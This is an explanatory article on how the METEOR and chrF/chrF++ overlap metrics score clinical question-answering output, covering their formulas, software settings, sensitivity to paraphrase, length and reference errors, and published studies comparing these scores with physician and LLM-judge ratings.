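Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, confirmed the choice of β = 2 with a different type of judgement, in which people rated each translation on its own instead of ranking several. On average, β = 2 and β = 3 gave the same results, but Popović preferred 2 because too much weight on recall can cause problems when developers use the metric to train or tune a system. One team had already gone back to β = 1 because their system produced overlong sentences when tuned with β = 3.

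In the 2016 paper, Popović also tested whether all six lengths should have equal weight. Single letters were the least informative, with a tau of 0.280 when used alone, against 0.367 for sequences of three. But leaving them out or giving them less weight brought no consistent improvement, so they still make up a sixth of both averages. Including them is harmless for ranking translations, but it explains why "high blood pressure" scores 10 and not 0.

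chrF++ was a response to the opposite worry, that chrF might be too generous. Popović noticed that some translations with low human ratings had high chrF scores, and added words to the calculation. chrF++ computes precision and recall for single words and for pairs of adjacent words as well, then averages over all eight kinds of n-gram. The formula and β stay the same. The average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.574 to 0.585, a small gain.

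The extra terms make chrF++ stricter about wording. "Renal failure" and "kidney failure" share one of two words but not the word pair, so their score drops from 45 to 40. The score for "carcinomas" against "carcinoma" drops from 97 to 83 because they don't match as whole words. Kamal and colleagues recommended chrF++ because it tolerates such pairs, but plain chrF is even more tolerant of them.

### Software and the meaning of a score

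Researchers can report chrF more clearly than METEOR because SacreBLEU, a widely used free program, prints the settings with each score. By default, it sets β to 2, compares sequences of up to six characters, ignores spaces and distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. It labels the score chrF2, or chrF2++ when words are also compared, where 2 is the value of β.

Capitals can greatly affect chrF scores in clinical text, where some notes have headings or whole passages in capitals. "HYPERTENSION" scores 0 against "hypertension" because no character matches. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for chrF(++)* gives an example with two sentence pairs that differ in a few capitals and in the order of two words. The chrF++ score rises from 82.9 to 92.1 when the text is lowercased. Hugging Face runs SacreBLEU's code, so the two should give the same scores with the same settings.

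NLTK's own version (Popovic, *Source code for nltk.translate.chrf_score*) sets β to 3 and reports scores from 0 to 1. It calculates an F-score for each character n-gram length and averages those, instead of averaging precision and recall first. For "renal failure" this makes almost no difference, and NLTK returns 0.44.

SacreBLEU and NLTK score very short answers differently. If both the candidate and the reference are "yes", SacreBLEU skips sequence lengths longer than the word and returns 100. NLTK counts those lengths as zero and returns 0.5 on its scale of 0 to 1. A test set with many one-word answers or abbreviations could therefore get much lower scores from NLTK, even for answers identical to the reference.

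Any two English texts of some length share many letters and short sequences of letters, so even poor matches score well above zero. A chrF score therefore can't be read as a percentage of correct content, whatever software computes it. NLTK's documentation includes two translations of a sentence about a guide that ensures the military obeys the Party. The good one scores 0.63, and a garbled one that ends "the activity guidebook that party direct" scores 0.33.

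Real systems usually score within a narrower range. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, four online systems that translated the same English news into German scored between 49 and 56 on chrF and between 15 and 27 on BLEU. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), a study of translation for emergencies, sets its chrF++ threshold at 45, which a human evaluation of whether the translations were usable preliminarily supports.

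The threshold of 45 should not carry over to medical answers. In the study by Kamal and colleagues, some dermatology notes scored above it and others below, and a correct answer of one or two words can score 6 or 100 depending on which term the expert chose.

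## What each kind of rewording costs

A correct clinical answer can differ from its reference in vocabulary, word order, length or choice of content, and sometimes the reference is wrong. The cost of each difference is easier to see if we write the formulas in terms of counts. Suppose m words match, the candidate has t words and the reference has r. Precision is then m/t, recall is m/r, and METEOR's F-score becomes

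Fmean = 10m / (t + 9r)

For any one sequence length, the chrF formula with β = 2 becomes

F = 5m / (t + 4r)

where m, t and r count character sequences. The real chrF score averages precision and recall over six lengths first, but it reacts to changes in much the same way.

New vocabulary lowers the score directly by reducing m. Extra words raise t, which lowers the score only slightly because r has nine times the weight of t in METEOR and four times in chrF. Omissions lower the score a lot because m falls while r stays the same. Word order affects METEOR only through the chunk penalty. In chrF, moving a phrase breaks the letter sequences at its edges, which lowers m slightly.

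### Synonyms, abbreviations and lay terms

If both texts have n words and m of them match, Fmean is m/n, so each unmatched word in an eight-word answer lowers Fmean by 1/8. The 2005 version of METEOR gives full credit for synonyms listed in WordNet, such as "probable" for "likely". NLTK misses this pair for the same reason that it misses "discontinue" and "stop".

Abbreviations and lay terms cost more, because one word often replaces several and METEOR pairs each word with only one other. Under Banerjee and Lavie's formulas, and with chrF on lowercase text without punctuation, some typical pairs score as follows:

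| Candidate | Reference | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure damages the kidneys | Hypertension damages the kidneys | 0.70 | 57 |
| Hypertension damages the kidneys | High blood pressure damages the kidneys | 0.51 | 51 |
| Smoking worsens chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Smoking worsens COPD | 0.57 | 61 |
| Smoking worsens COPD | Smoking worsens chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.33 | 33 |
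| Bladder NOS | C67.9 | 0 | 0 |

The same two sentences get different scores depending on which one is the reference. If the reference spells out "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", an answer with "COPD" leaves four of the reference's six words unmatched. If the answer spells out the name and the reference abbreviates it, the extra unmatched words are only in the answer, where they count for less. Lay terms are often longer than technical ones, so a plain-language answer scored against a technical reference tends to lose less than the reverse. Capital letters lower the abbreviation's score further. SacreBLEU's chrF is case-sensitive by default, which reduces the score for "COPD" against the full name from 33 to 29.

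The last pair in the table comes from *CRISS*, in which Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built for cancer registrars, the specialists who code tumour records. "Bladder NOS" (not otherwise specified) and "C67.9" are the name and code of the same tumour site. They have no letters in common, so neither metric can give any credit.

Unmatched words can also lower the METEOR score a second time, by splitting up the matches around them. Suppose an answer rewords a 10-word reference by replacing five words with five that METEOR cannot match. If the new words are all at the end, the matched words form one chunk and the score is 0.50. If every second word is new, no two matches are adjacent, so the penalty reaches its maximum and the score is 0.25. Paraphrasing usually spreads new words through a sentence, so real answers are probably closer to the second case.

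A better medical thesaurus should reduce these losses, and there is some evidence of how much. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, the HIV benchmark that draws on the Unified Medical Language System, had GPT-4o reword their reference answers without changing the meaning. They then scored the reworded answers against the originals. Their metric extracts the medical terms from both texts, counts the matches and computes an F-score that weights precision and recall equally.

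Without synonyms, the rewritten answers scored 0.47 on average. Adding synonyms from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, raised the average to 0.49, and adding synonyms from WordNet instead raised it to 0.50. The best version, MedSynF1, reached 0.53. It used a synonym dictionary that GPT-4o had compiled from the terms in the reference answers, and it also reduced each word to its dictionary form.

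The MedSynF1 figure does not apply directly to METEOR or chrF, but it does show how little synonyms can help. A dictionary made for these answers, plus the handling of word endings, recovered only 0.06 of the missing 0.53. The researchers chose this version because it scored highest on the rewritten answers, so its score of 0.53 may be slightly too high. They assumed that the rewritten answers were correct, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave them between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5. However, GPT-4o had also written them, and the researchers had chosen the judge's prompt because it gave such answers high scores.

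*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) appears to find the opposite. The researchers used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write six rephrased versions of other models' medical answers, then scored them again. BLEU and ROUGE scores changed little. According to the paper, this is because rephrasing tends to keep words like "diagnosis" and the names of medicines, so the core vocabulary still matches. Scores from Prometheus, the LLM judge in the comparison, changed most, apparently because it is sensitive to punctuation and formatting.

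The two findings are compatible. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues started from a perfect match and measured how much rewriting lowered the score. The other test started from answers that already differed from their references, so their scores were already low and could not fall much further. Its result also depends on the rephrasing being mild. A model polishing a sentence will usually keep "ibuprofen", but a doctor explaining the same point to a patient may write "your painkillers" instead.

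### Word order and sentence structure

METEOR's order penalty halves the score when no two matched words are adjacent, so even an answer with perfect precision and recall can get 0.50. Ordinary changes of structure lower the score far less. For example, if the reference is "The scan showed pneumonia, so doctors gave antibiotics" and the candidate is "Doctors gave antibiotics because the scan showed pneumonia", seven of the eight words match, in two chunks. The F-score is 0.875, and METEOR gives 0.86. Reversing the clauses adds a penalty of only about 1%, and the rest of the loss comes from "because", which has no match in the reference. chrF gives 88, because the letter sequences change only where the clauses join.

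One of the rewritten answers in HIVMedQA shows a larger effect. The reference is "Cryptosporidium parvum is the most likely causal organism", and GPT-4o's version is "The organism most likely responsible is Cryptosporidium parvum". Seven of eight words match again, but in five chunks: "the", "organism", "most likely", "is" and "Cryptosporidium parvum". The penalty of 0.5 × (5/7)³, or 18%, lowers the METEOR score from 0.875 to 0.72. chrF gives 68. MedSynF1 ignores order and gave this answer a perfect 1.0.

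Short sentences like these are the most vulnerable to the penalty, since moving a few words can break up most of the matches. In the antibiotics case, the good answer had 32 matches with the clinician's. The penalty would be under 1% if those matches formed 8 chunks, 6% if they formed 16, and 21% if they formed 24. A long answer therefore loses much to the penalty only if most of its matches are isolated words, which happens more often because the vocabulary changed than because the order did.

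The penalty also depends on the software: for eight matches in two chunks, it is 0.8% under the 2005 formula and 45% with Meteor 1.5's default settings. But Meteor 1.5 would deduct 40% even if the eight matches formed a single chunk, so the reordering itself lowers its score by only about 10%.

### Length

Suppose an answer contains the whole eight-word reference and adds 32 words about alternatives and warning signs. Its precision is 8/40, or 0.2, and its recall is 1. METEOR gives 10 × 8 / (40 + 72), or about 0.71. With the same precision and recall, chrF gives 56 out of 100.

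Suppose the reference is "Stop ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys" and the whole answer is "Stop ibuprofen". Precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. METEOR's F-score is 0.27, which the chunk penalty lowers to 0.25, and the same precision and recall give 29 in chrF. The short answer loses about three quarters of its score even though all its words are in the reference, while the long answer keeps most of its score despite being 80% extra material.

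In general, a candidate that contains the whole reference and is k times as long scores about 10/(k + 9) on METEOR and 5/(k + 4) on chrF. A candidate that uses only words from the reference and is one kth as long scores about 10/(9k + 1) on METEOR and 5/(4k + 1) on chrF. The METEOR figures leave out its chunk penalty, which is small when the matched words form long runs.

| Length of candidate, relative to reference | METEOR | chrF |
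|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.53 | 36 |
| 5 times | 0.71 | 56 |
| Twice | 0.91 | 83 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 100 |
| Half | 0.53 | 56 |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 29 |
| A tenth | 0.11 | 12 |

Extra words alone halve a METEOR score only when the answer is 11 times as long as the reference, or 6 times for chrF. Cutting an answer to a little under half the reference's length also halves either score. Both metrics therefore penalize brevity and new vocabulary more than added detail. This is a problem for medical answers, because two sentences may be the best reply to a patient's yes-or-no question.

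Added detail lowers a score only slightly if it is short relative to the reference, but some medical references are just a few words long. One dermatology answer that Yim and colleagues print reads, in English, "Consider Plantar wart." A 60-word reply that contains these three words and also explains the treatment is 20 times as long. It scores about 0.34 on METEOR and about 21 on chrF.

Metrics that weight precision and recall equally are much harsher on long answers, and studies that use them can give a misleading picture of METEOR and chrF. With a balanced F-score, a complete answer five times as long as the reference gets 0.33. MedSynF1 is balanced in this way. On the question about Cryptosporidium, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, named the right organism (though not the species) after a long clause about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. MedSynF1 gave it 0.15. The same two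 answers score quite differently on METEOR and chrF:

| Answer | MedSynF1 | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rewritten reference | 1.00 | 0.72 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer | 0.15 | 0.64 | 51 |

Gemini's answer has 33 words and matches seven of the reference's eight, so its recall is high. Its METEOR score is 0.64 at best, or slightly lower if METEOR matches the reference's "the" to an earlier "the" in the answer. On another question, Gemini correctly diagnosed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection, and surrounded the diagnosis with an explanation of the symptoms. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues call this response accurate and well reasoned, but its MedSynF1 score was 0.20. They attribute the low score to the response's length and different sentence structure. METEOR and chrF would probably have scored it higher than MedSynF1 did, as they did the first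 answer.

Across all questions, the ten models scored between 0.14 and 0.23 on MedSynF1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, averaged 0.17. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model that the researchers included as an example of poor performance, averaged 0.15. The GPT-4o judge rated Claude's comprehension at 4.08 out of 5 and Llama's at 2.18. No clinicians checked those ratings, but the gap is wide, and the researchers describe plainly wrong advice from Llama, such as taking HIV drugs less often as the viral load rises. Because of differences in length and phrasing, the MedSynF1 scores showed almost none of this gap in quality.

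Seth and colleagues had a similar problem with ROUGE. Their chatbot explained its reasoning, while the reference answers were concise, so correct explanations had no matching text in the references. On the easy questions, where LLM judges gave several models more than 4 out of 5, the average ROUGE score over all models was 0.07. On the hard questions it was 0.11, although no model's judge score reached 3. The answers to hard questions evidently repeated more of the references' terminology, even when they applied the coding rules wrongly.

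### A different but valid choice of content

Two good answers may also cover different points, as the two explanations of the emergency aortic repair did. A synonym list doesn't help here, because a point made in only one answer has no equivalent wording in the other.

This loss compounds with the loss from new vocabulary. If two equally long answers share half their content and use the same words for half of that, only a quarter of their words match, so the F-score is 0.25 before any chunk penalty. Matches on common words like "the" and "of" raise this somewhat, but they do so for wrong answers too.

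This happens between experts too. In Yim and colleagues' wound-care test, the physicians' English answers scored less than half the maximum ROUGE-L against their colleagues' answers, even with two references to match.

Metrics that allow for different wording did not close the gap. The physicians scored 0.66 on BERTScore, which compares words by vectors from a language model, and 0.55 with GPT-4o as a judge. In Chinese, the scores were 0.69 and 0.66. The GPT-4o result is more informative because a language model can recognise a paraphrase. A complete and correct answer scored 1 and an incomplete but partly correct one scored 0.5, so an average of 0.55 suggests that GPT-4o often rated one physician's answer as incomplete when comparing it with the others'. Much of the difference between the physicians was probably in what they chose to mention. GPT-4o may also have been too strict, since the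 human experts accepted nearly all of these answers.

The test produced no METEOR scores, but Yim and colleagues list a score of 0.131 from earlier work on MedDialog, a collection of online conversations between patients and doctors with a single reference each. If the generated and reference replies were about equally long, that score means that between 13% and 26% of the words matched, depending on the chunk penalty. With so little overlap, the score mostly reflects how much wording the two replies happen to share and doesn't measure whether the generated replies were good.

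Adding more references reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a shared task in which systems rewrote sentences from medical research abstracts for the general public. The organisers had four references written for each sentence, but n-gram metrics still generally agreed poorly with human judgements of accuracy and simplicity. A writer simplifying a text may add an explanation or leave out a detail, and four references won't cover every good way to do this. Doctors have even more freedom when they answer open questions.

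Overlap metrics also handle caution badly. In the study by Seth and colleagues, commercial models qualified their answer, asked for more information or declined to decide in 23.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for models that ran locally. On average, the local models' answers contained 40% of the words in the references, compared with 29% for the commercial models' answers. Asking for a missing pathology report may be the best response, but the request shares few words with the reference, which usually states a definite code. Seth and colleagues think this accounts for part of the local models' lead on text similarity, and warn that the lead does not show better reasoning. Experts did not review the answers, so it is unclear how often the caution was justified.

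### Errors in the reference

Everything so far assumes that the reference is correct. When it isn't, a correct answer loses points for the words that make it correct. Suppose a patient has chronic heart failure, but the reference reads "Heart failure is resolved". The correct answer "Heart failure is chronic" scores 0.74 on METEOR and 61 on chrF, while an answer that repeats the error scores 0.99 and 100. Better matching would not help, because the correct answer contradicts the reference, and a metric that measured agreement in meaning perfectly would score it even lower.

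The example follows a real pattern. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) introduces a set of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. A program generated the reference answers from the notes, and Stinard, an emergency physician, then corrected 54 of them. In a later audit, Stinard compared the references for 120 of the questions with the patients' records. Most questions came up twice, with answers from two versions of a question-answering system, for a total of 241 ratings.

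Only 44% of the ratings were "fully correct", while 29.5% were "wrong" and 19.5% called for revision. The most common fault was misreading clinical phrasing. Doctors write "history of heart failure" when the patient still has the condition, but the program treated it as resolved. Other references directly contradicted the record. In one, the patient had no pitting oedema (swelling that keeps a dent when pressed), although the examination notes recorded it in both legs.

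The quality varied greatly with the kind of question:

| Topic of the question | References rated fully correct |
|---|---|
| Changes between hospital stays | 0% |
| Past conditions | 37% |
| Uncertain findings | 40% |
| Order of events | 50% |
| Family history | 70% |

The questions about changes failed completely because the program did not distinguish drugs given in hospital, such as heparin and intravenous antibiotics, from the drugs that patients took home.

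These faults affected the automatic scores. ClinicalBench's simple scorer, which looks for keywords in the answer, agreed with the physician on 54% of answers and was too strict on 40%. Stinard traced 63% of the overly strict scores to the reference. Agreement rose to 64% where the reference was correct. The scorer is much cruder than METEOR or chrF, but those metrics would have compared the answers with the same faulty references.

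The audit's main weakness is that a single physician, Stinard, carried it out and had also designed the benchmark and the system under test. Stinard did not know which version of the system had produced each answer, which reduces the risk of bias in the answer ratings but does little to reduce it in the reference ratings. Two outside physicians later reviewed 100 items and found faults in 61% and 64% of the references, so Stinard's figure of 56% does not look too severe.

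A program wrote most of the references behind this rate and kept making the same few mistakes, so the rate probably does not apply to references that experts write. The wound-care physicians in Yim and colleagues' study accepted all but 2.5% of each other's answers, which suggests that expert-written references are far more reliable. Developers who generate references automatically cannot assume that theirs are as reliable.

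## How a wrong answer can outscore a correct paraphrase

A wrong answer can outscore a correct paraphrase if it keeps the reference's phrasing. For example, if the reference is "Stop ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys", the candidate "Continue ibuprofen because it can protect the kidneys" reverses both the instruction and the reason. Yet six of its eight words match, in two chunks, "ibuprofen because it can" and "the kidneys". Precision and recall are both 0.75, and the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or 0.0185, so the METEOR score is 0.74, compared with 0.24 for the correct paraphrase.

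Other METEOR implementations also score the wrong answer above the correct one. NLTK gives 0.74 for the wrong answer and 0.06 for the correct one. Meteor 1.5 gives about 0.35 and 0.15, under the same assumptions as before. The chrF scores are 67 for the wrong answer and 26 for the correct one.

### Errors of one or two words

When the reference is "hypertension", the wrong answer "hypotension" has a chrF score of about 56 out of 100, while the correct answer "high blood pressure" scores 10. "Hypotension" means the opposite, low blood pressure, but it shares "hyp" and "tension" with the reference. Averaged over the six sequence lengths, its precision is 0.606 and its recall is 0.544, so its score is 5 × 0.606 × 0.544 / (4 × 0.606 + 0.544), or about 0.56.

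METEOR gives both of these terms zero when they stand alone, but inside a sentence it also scores the wrong one higher. The next table uses the 2005 formula for METEOR and lowercase text without punctuation for chrF.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has hypertension | The patient has high blood pressure | Yes | 0.70 | 53 |
| | The patient has hypotension | No | 0.74 | 80 |
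| Aspirin is not safe for this patient | This patient should avoid aspirin | Yes | 0.38 | 50 |
| | Aspirin is safe for this patient | No | 0.85 | 81 |
| Take 5 mg of warfarin once a day | One 5 mg warfarin tablet daily | Yes | 0.33 | 38 |
| | Take 50 mg of warfarin once a day | No | 0.86 | 87 |

The last candidate multiplies the dose of a blood thinner by ten and gets the highest METEOR and chrF scores in the table. The examples are invented, so they show how the ranking fails but not how often.

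### Why a serious error costs so little

Both metrics count units of text, and neither formula accounts for how an error would affect a patient. If two candidates are both as long as the reference, the one with fewer changed words gets the higher METEOR score, ignoring the order penalty. A serious medical error may change only a negation, a dose or a drug name, while a correct paraphrase usually changes many more words.

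Longer answers make this worse, because each word is a smaller share of the total. A copy of the clinician's 64-word answer about the antibiotics, with "necessary" changed to "unnecessary", would score about 0.98 on METEOR. The good AI answer to that question, which has 32 exact matches, would score 0.49 before any order penalty.

Meteor 1.5 gives function words less weight, which probably makes the penalty for a missing negation even smaller, since "no" and "not" are so common that they very likely count as function words. In chrF, a word's weight depends mostly on its length. A wrong drug name with a completely different spelling therefore lowers the score more than a missing "not" does, and changing "5" to "50" adds only one character.

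*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics by inserting one error at a time into about 1,000 good English translations and checking whether each metric scored the original above the damaged version. For critical errors, which include negations, antonyms, wrong numbers and wrong names, METEOR scored the original higher in 83% of pairs and chrF in 91%.

These figures come from a much easier task than grading answers. The two versions of a translation were identical except for the error, so any drop in score counted as a success. The test never compared a flawed near-copy with a correct paraphrase.

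One kind of critical error adds a word that changes the meaning, such as turning "Plants look their best" into "Power plants look their best". METEOR scored the original higher in 99% of these pairs, but the size of the drop is more informative. It averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations, about the same as when the last word of a sentence was repeated four times, which Karpinska and colleagues class as a minor error. chrF fell by about 0.14 standard deviations for the added word and 0.17 for the repetition.

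Negation also affects comparisons between translation systems. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compares how systems in a 2018 competition ranked on sentences with and without negation. For many language pairs, including Russian and Chinese into English, BLEU, METEOR and chrF++ agreed less with human ratings when the sentences contained negation. METEOR and chrF++ still agreed with the ratings more than BLEU did.

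### Wrong answers in tests of question answering

In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) tested METEOR on answers to school and university questions. They had a language model write about 8,800 answers, each meant to fit one of eight classes, from an exact match with the reference to a contradiction of it. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of the answers and mostly agreed with the intended classes.

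When one answer was more correct than the other, METEOR gave it the higher score in 53.7% of pairs. Some comparisons went much worse:

| More correct answer | Less correct answer | METEOR scored the more correct one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alternative to the reference | Wrong answer | 39.9% |
| Reference content plus a true detail | Reference content plus a false detail | 36.4% |
| Same meaning in other words | Part of the reference | 41.3% |
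| Reference content plus a true detail | Part of the reference | 70.7% |

The result in the last row follows from METEOR's heavy weight on recall. In the second row, METEOR penalizes a true detail and a false one of the same length equally if neither is in the reference.

Yotkova and colleagues counted ties as failures, and two short answers can easily tie at zero, so percentages below 50 do not prove that METEOR prefers wrong answers. Their comparison of class averages is less open to this objection. In 12 of the 25 pairs of classes they compared, METEOR's average score was no higher for the more correct class than for the less correct one. They did not test chrF, and their questions were not specifically clinical.

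A simpler overlap test has accepted wrong answers to questions about clinical records. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that accepts an answer if it contains at least half of the expected answer's words. The test accepted 9.6% of one system's answers, while an LLM judge accepted 1.2%. In one group of nine questions, four answers passed the test and none passed the judge. The paper's explanation is that the system repeated vocabulary related to the question without answering it. The groups were small and the judge was not a clinician, but the test has no protection against such answers.

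### A study of small open models

The clearest medical example comes from *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026). The study compares four open models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters and are small enough to run on a workstation, with GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial OpenAI model. Buskila drew 50 questions from MedQuAD, which is based on US government health websites, and 50 from MedicationQA, which covers consumers' questions about drugs. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 5,000 answers.

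Buskila scored the answers against the references with several overlap metrics, including ROUGE-L and token F1, which weights precision and recall equally over single words. The study also used BERTScore and an LLM judge that rated correctness and safety from 0 to 1. It did not use METEOR or chrF.

One question was about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a disease that causes benign bone tumours. The reference answer is two genes, EXT1 and EXT2. GPT-4.1-nano gave both, while MedGemma 1.5 4B, a Google model trained on medical text, gave a different gene, GNAS.

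| | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (wrong gene) | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (correct genes) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

The wrong answer shared slightly more generic wording with the reference. The overlap scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the metrics do not detect the error, but they do not strongly reward it either. Readers can confirm the error without trusting the judge by comparing the gene names with the reference.

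The pattern also appears in the averages for MedQuAD. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, had a higher token F1 than GPT-4.1-nano (0.287 against 0.266) but a lower judge score (0.565 against 0.733). The confidence intervals overlap for token F1 but not for the judge score. Buskila attributes the difference to GPT-4.1-nano's tendency to reword and restructure its answers.

A model's repeated answers to the same question can vary widely in wording while their content barely changes. Although Buskila used a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, between 76% and 99% of each model's answers to the same question were unique. Gemma 3 4B, another Google model, answered a question about afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, in ten different wordings. The ten answers had nearly the same content and an average judge score of 0.95. Small details differed, with one answer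 mentioning onset in infancy and another mentioning joints and muscles.

An overlap metric would probably score those ten answers somewhat differently, although they are about equally good. A small score difference between two individual answers may therefore reflect only chance differences in wording.

Only the judge, a language model with 20 billion parameters, rated the study's answers for correctness and safety; no clinicians did. Buskila had the judge grade a sample of answers five times. Its grades were very consistent on MedQuAD, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, and less so on MedicationQA, at 0.69. But consistent grades can still be wrong. When asked whether alprazolam, a sedative, can lower blood pressure, GPT-4.1-nano replied cautiously that it is not a usual treatment for hypertension and scored 0.04. Gemma 3 4B said yes and scored 0.83 because it agreed with a narrow reference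 that describes such an effect in emergency patients.

### The chance floor

Even an answer to a different question shares some words with the reference. The average score of these mismatched answers is the chance floor, and a score means little unless the reader knows how far above that floor it is.

For example, "Wash the towel because it can spread lice" might answer a question about head lice. It shares "the" and "because it can" with the ibuprofen reference, so it scores 0.47 on METEOR. Its chrF score is 35. The correct paraphrase scores only 0.24 on METEOR and 26 on chrF.

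That sentence is short and happens to share a grammatical structure with the reference. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured on a large scale how high unrelated answers score. They had five language models answer 11,528 questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and scored each answer against the replies that people had posted. They then paired every question with an answer to a different question and scored the answers again. Both times, they kept each answer's highest score against any of the replies.

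| | Real answers, range over five models | Shuffled answers, average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word order) | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 5.4 to 7.2 | 1.5 |

Answers shuffled among questions earned about three quarters of the BLEU-1 score of real ones, about two thirds of the ROUGE-L score, and a quarter of the ROUGE-2 score. Unrelated texts still share common words like "the", but they share fewer of the word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts.

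RECOM has no figures for METEOR or chrF. Both probably have a considerable floor too, since METEOR counts single words and chrF includes single letters, but that floor would need to be measured on medical answers. The RECOM values should not carry over, because the median question had 14 replies, which gave every answer many chances to match. Averaging over the replies instead of taking the best made all the scores much lower, but shuffled answers still scored between 50% and 70% of the real ROUGE-L score.

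*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that ROUGE-L barely separated strong answers from trivial baselines on questions asking for a long explanation, and that even the strong answers scored low.

### What a low score can tell a reader

A low METEOR or chrF score means that the candidate shares little wording with the reference. The answer may be wrong, or it may be correct but use other terms, be much shorter, or make different valid points. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. The correct ibuprofen paraphrase scored below an irrelevant answer, so even a score that low does not prove an error.

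The highest realistic score for a reworded answer is also far below the maximum. On the HIV questions, the rewritten references scored 0.53 on the medical overlap score, while the best models scored 0.18 on one of the harder groups of questions. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues attribute that gap to imprecise paraphrasing, missing details and irrelevant additions. Only some of these are medical faults, and the score does not measure how much each contributes.

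A low average over a whole test set is more useful. If a system's real answers score no higher than its shuffled ones, it may be refusing to answer, writing in the wrong format or missing the topic, and someone should read a sample. Krishnappa and colleagues point out that scoring higher than the shuffled answers shows only that the real answers relate to their questions, not that they are good. A wrong answer such as "Continue ibuprofen" can also be on topic.

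Developers can measure the lower and upper limits of these scores on their own data. Shuffling the answers among the questions gives the lower limit, and scoring a second expert's answers against the references gives a realistic upper limit. Comparing a METEOR score of 0.25 with these limits could show that it is close to what another doctor would get, or no better than the score for an answer to a different question.

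## How far the scores agree with physicians on single answers

To find out how often METEOR and chrF mis-score real answers, researchers need a large set of answers with physician ratings and separately computed metric scores. Answer-level agreement is the correlation between those ratings and scores.

### Questions about rare diseases

In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested METEOR on answers to 25 patient questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, four rare diseases in which the lymphatic system develops abnormally. Seven language models answered each question, giving 175 answers. Three specialists rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

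The researchers had no expert-written references, so they used GPT-4's answers as the references because the physicians had rated them highest, at 4.77 on average. They scored the other six models' 150 answers with four metrics and with six LLM judges that were also given the reference.

| Method | Spearman's rho with physicians' ratings |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BLEU | 0.361 |
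| BERTScore | 0.406 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B as judge (lowest of six) | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.727 |
| GPT-4 as judge (highest of six) | 0.758 |

If scores and ratings are both roughly normally distributed, a rho of 0.240 means that METEOR ranks two randomly chosen answers in the same order as the physicians about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same conversion gives about 64% for BERTScore and 78% for the GPT-4 judge.

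With 150 answers, the 95% confidence interval for METEOR's correlation is roughly 0.08 to 0.39. BLEU's is about 0.21 to 0.50, so METEOR could rank last by chance. The GPT-4 judge's is 0.68 to 0.82, which is too far above METEOR's for chance to explain the gap. These intervals treat the answers as independent, which is only approximately true because each question has six answers.

If METEOR really is worse than BLEU here, its weight on recall may be the reason. The physicians rated accuracy, not completeness, so a short answer without errors could get a 5 and still lose most of its METEOR score for what it left out. BLEU is based on precision, which is closer to what the physicians rated. The study did not test this explanation.

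METEOR scores also seem to depend heavily on which model wrote the answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The average METEOR score was 0.13 for Gemma 2's answers and 0.34 for Qwen 2's. Based on the published means and standard deviations, differences between models account for about 56% of the variation in METEOR scores but only about 7% of the variation in physicians' ratings. Every model wrote both accurate and inaccurate answers, but each model's METEOR scores stayed within a fairly narrow range, probably because of its usual length and phrasing.

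### References written by a model

Because GPT-4 wrote the references, the overlap metrics measured how closely an answer matched GPT-4's wording. A physician would probably have written less and might have chosen other points. It is hard to tell whether using GPT-4's references raised or lowered METEOR's correlation with the physicians' ratings. Errors in the references are unlikely to explain much, since the physicians rated the references highly.

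Excluding GPT-4's answers from the comparison also removed many of the best answers. A narrower range of quality usually lowers correlations, but it would have lowered the judges' correlations too.

The choice of references may have helped the GPT-4 judge, because it was comparing other models' answers with its own. Zhao and colleagues also had the judges grade without a reference. GPT-4's correlation dropped to 0.69 in their table and 0.66 in their text, still far above any overlap metric. DeepSeek-R1-14B's dropped from 0.51 to 0.18, below METEOR's. Most of GPT-4's lead therefore does not depend on having its own answers as references, but a weaker judge may be of little use without a reference.

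Even the best judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were far from interchangeable with a physician. When the researchers grouped all ratings into low accuracy (1 to 3) and high accuracy (4 or 5), each model's correlation with the physicians was only about 0.5.

### Disagreement among the physicians

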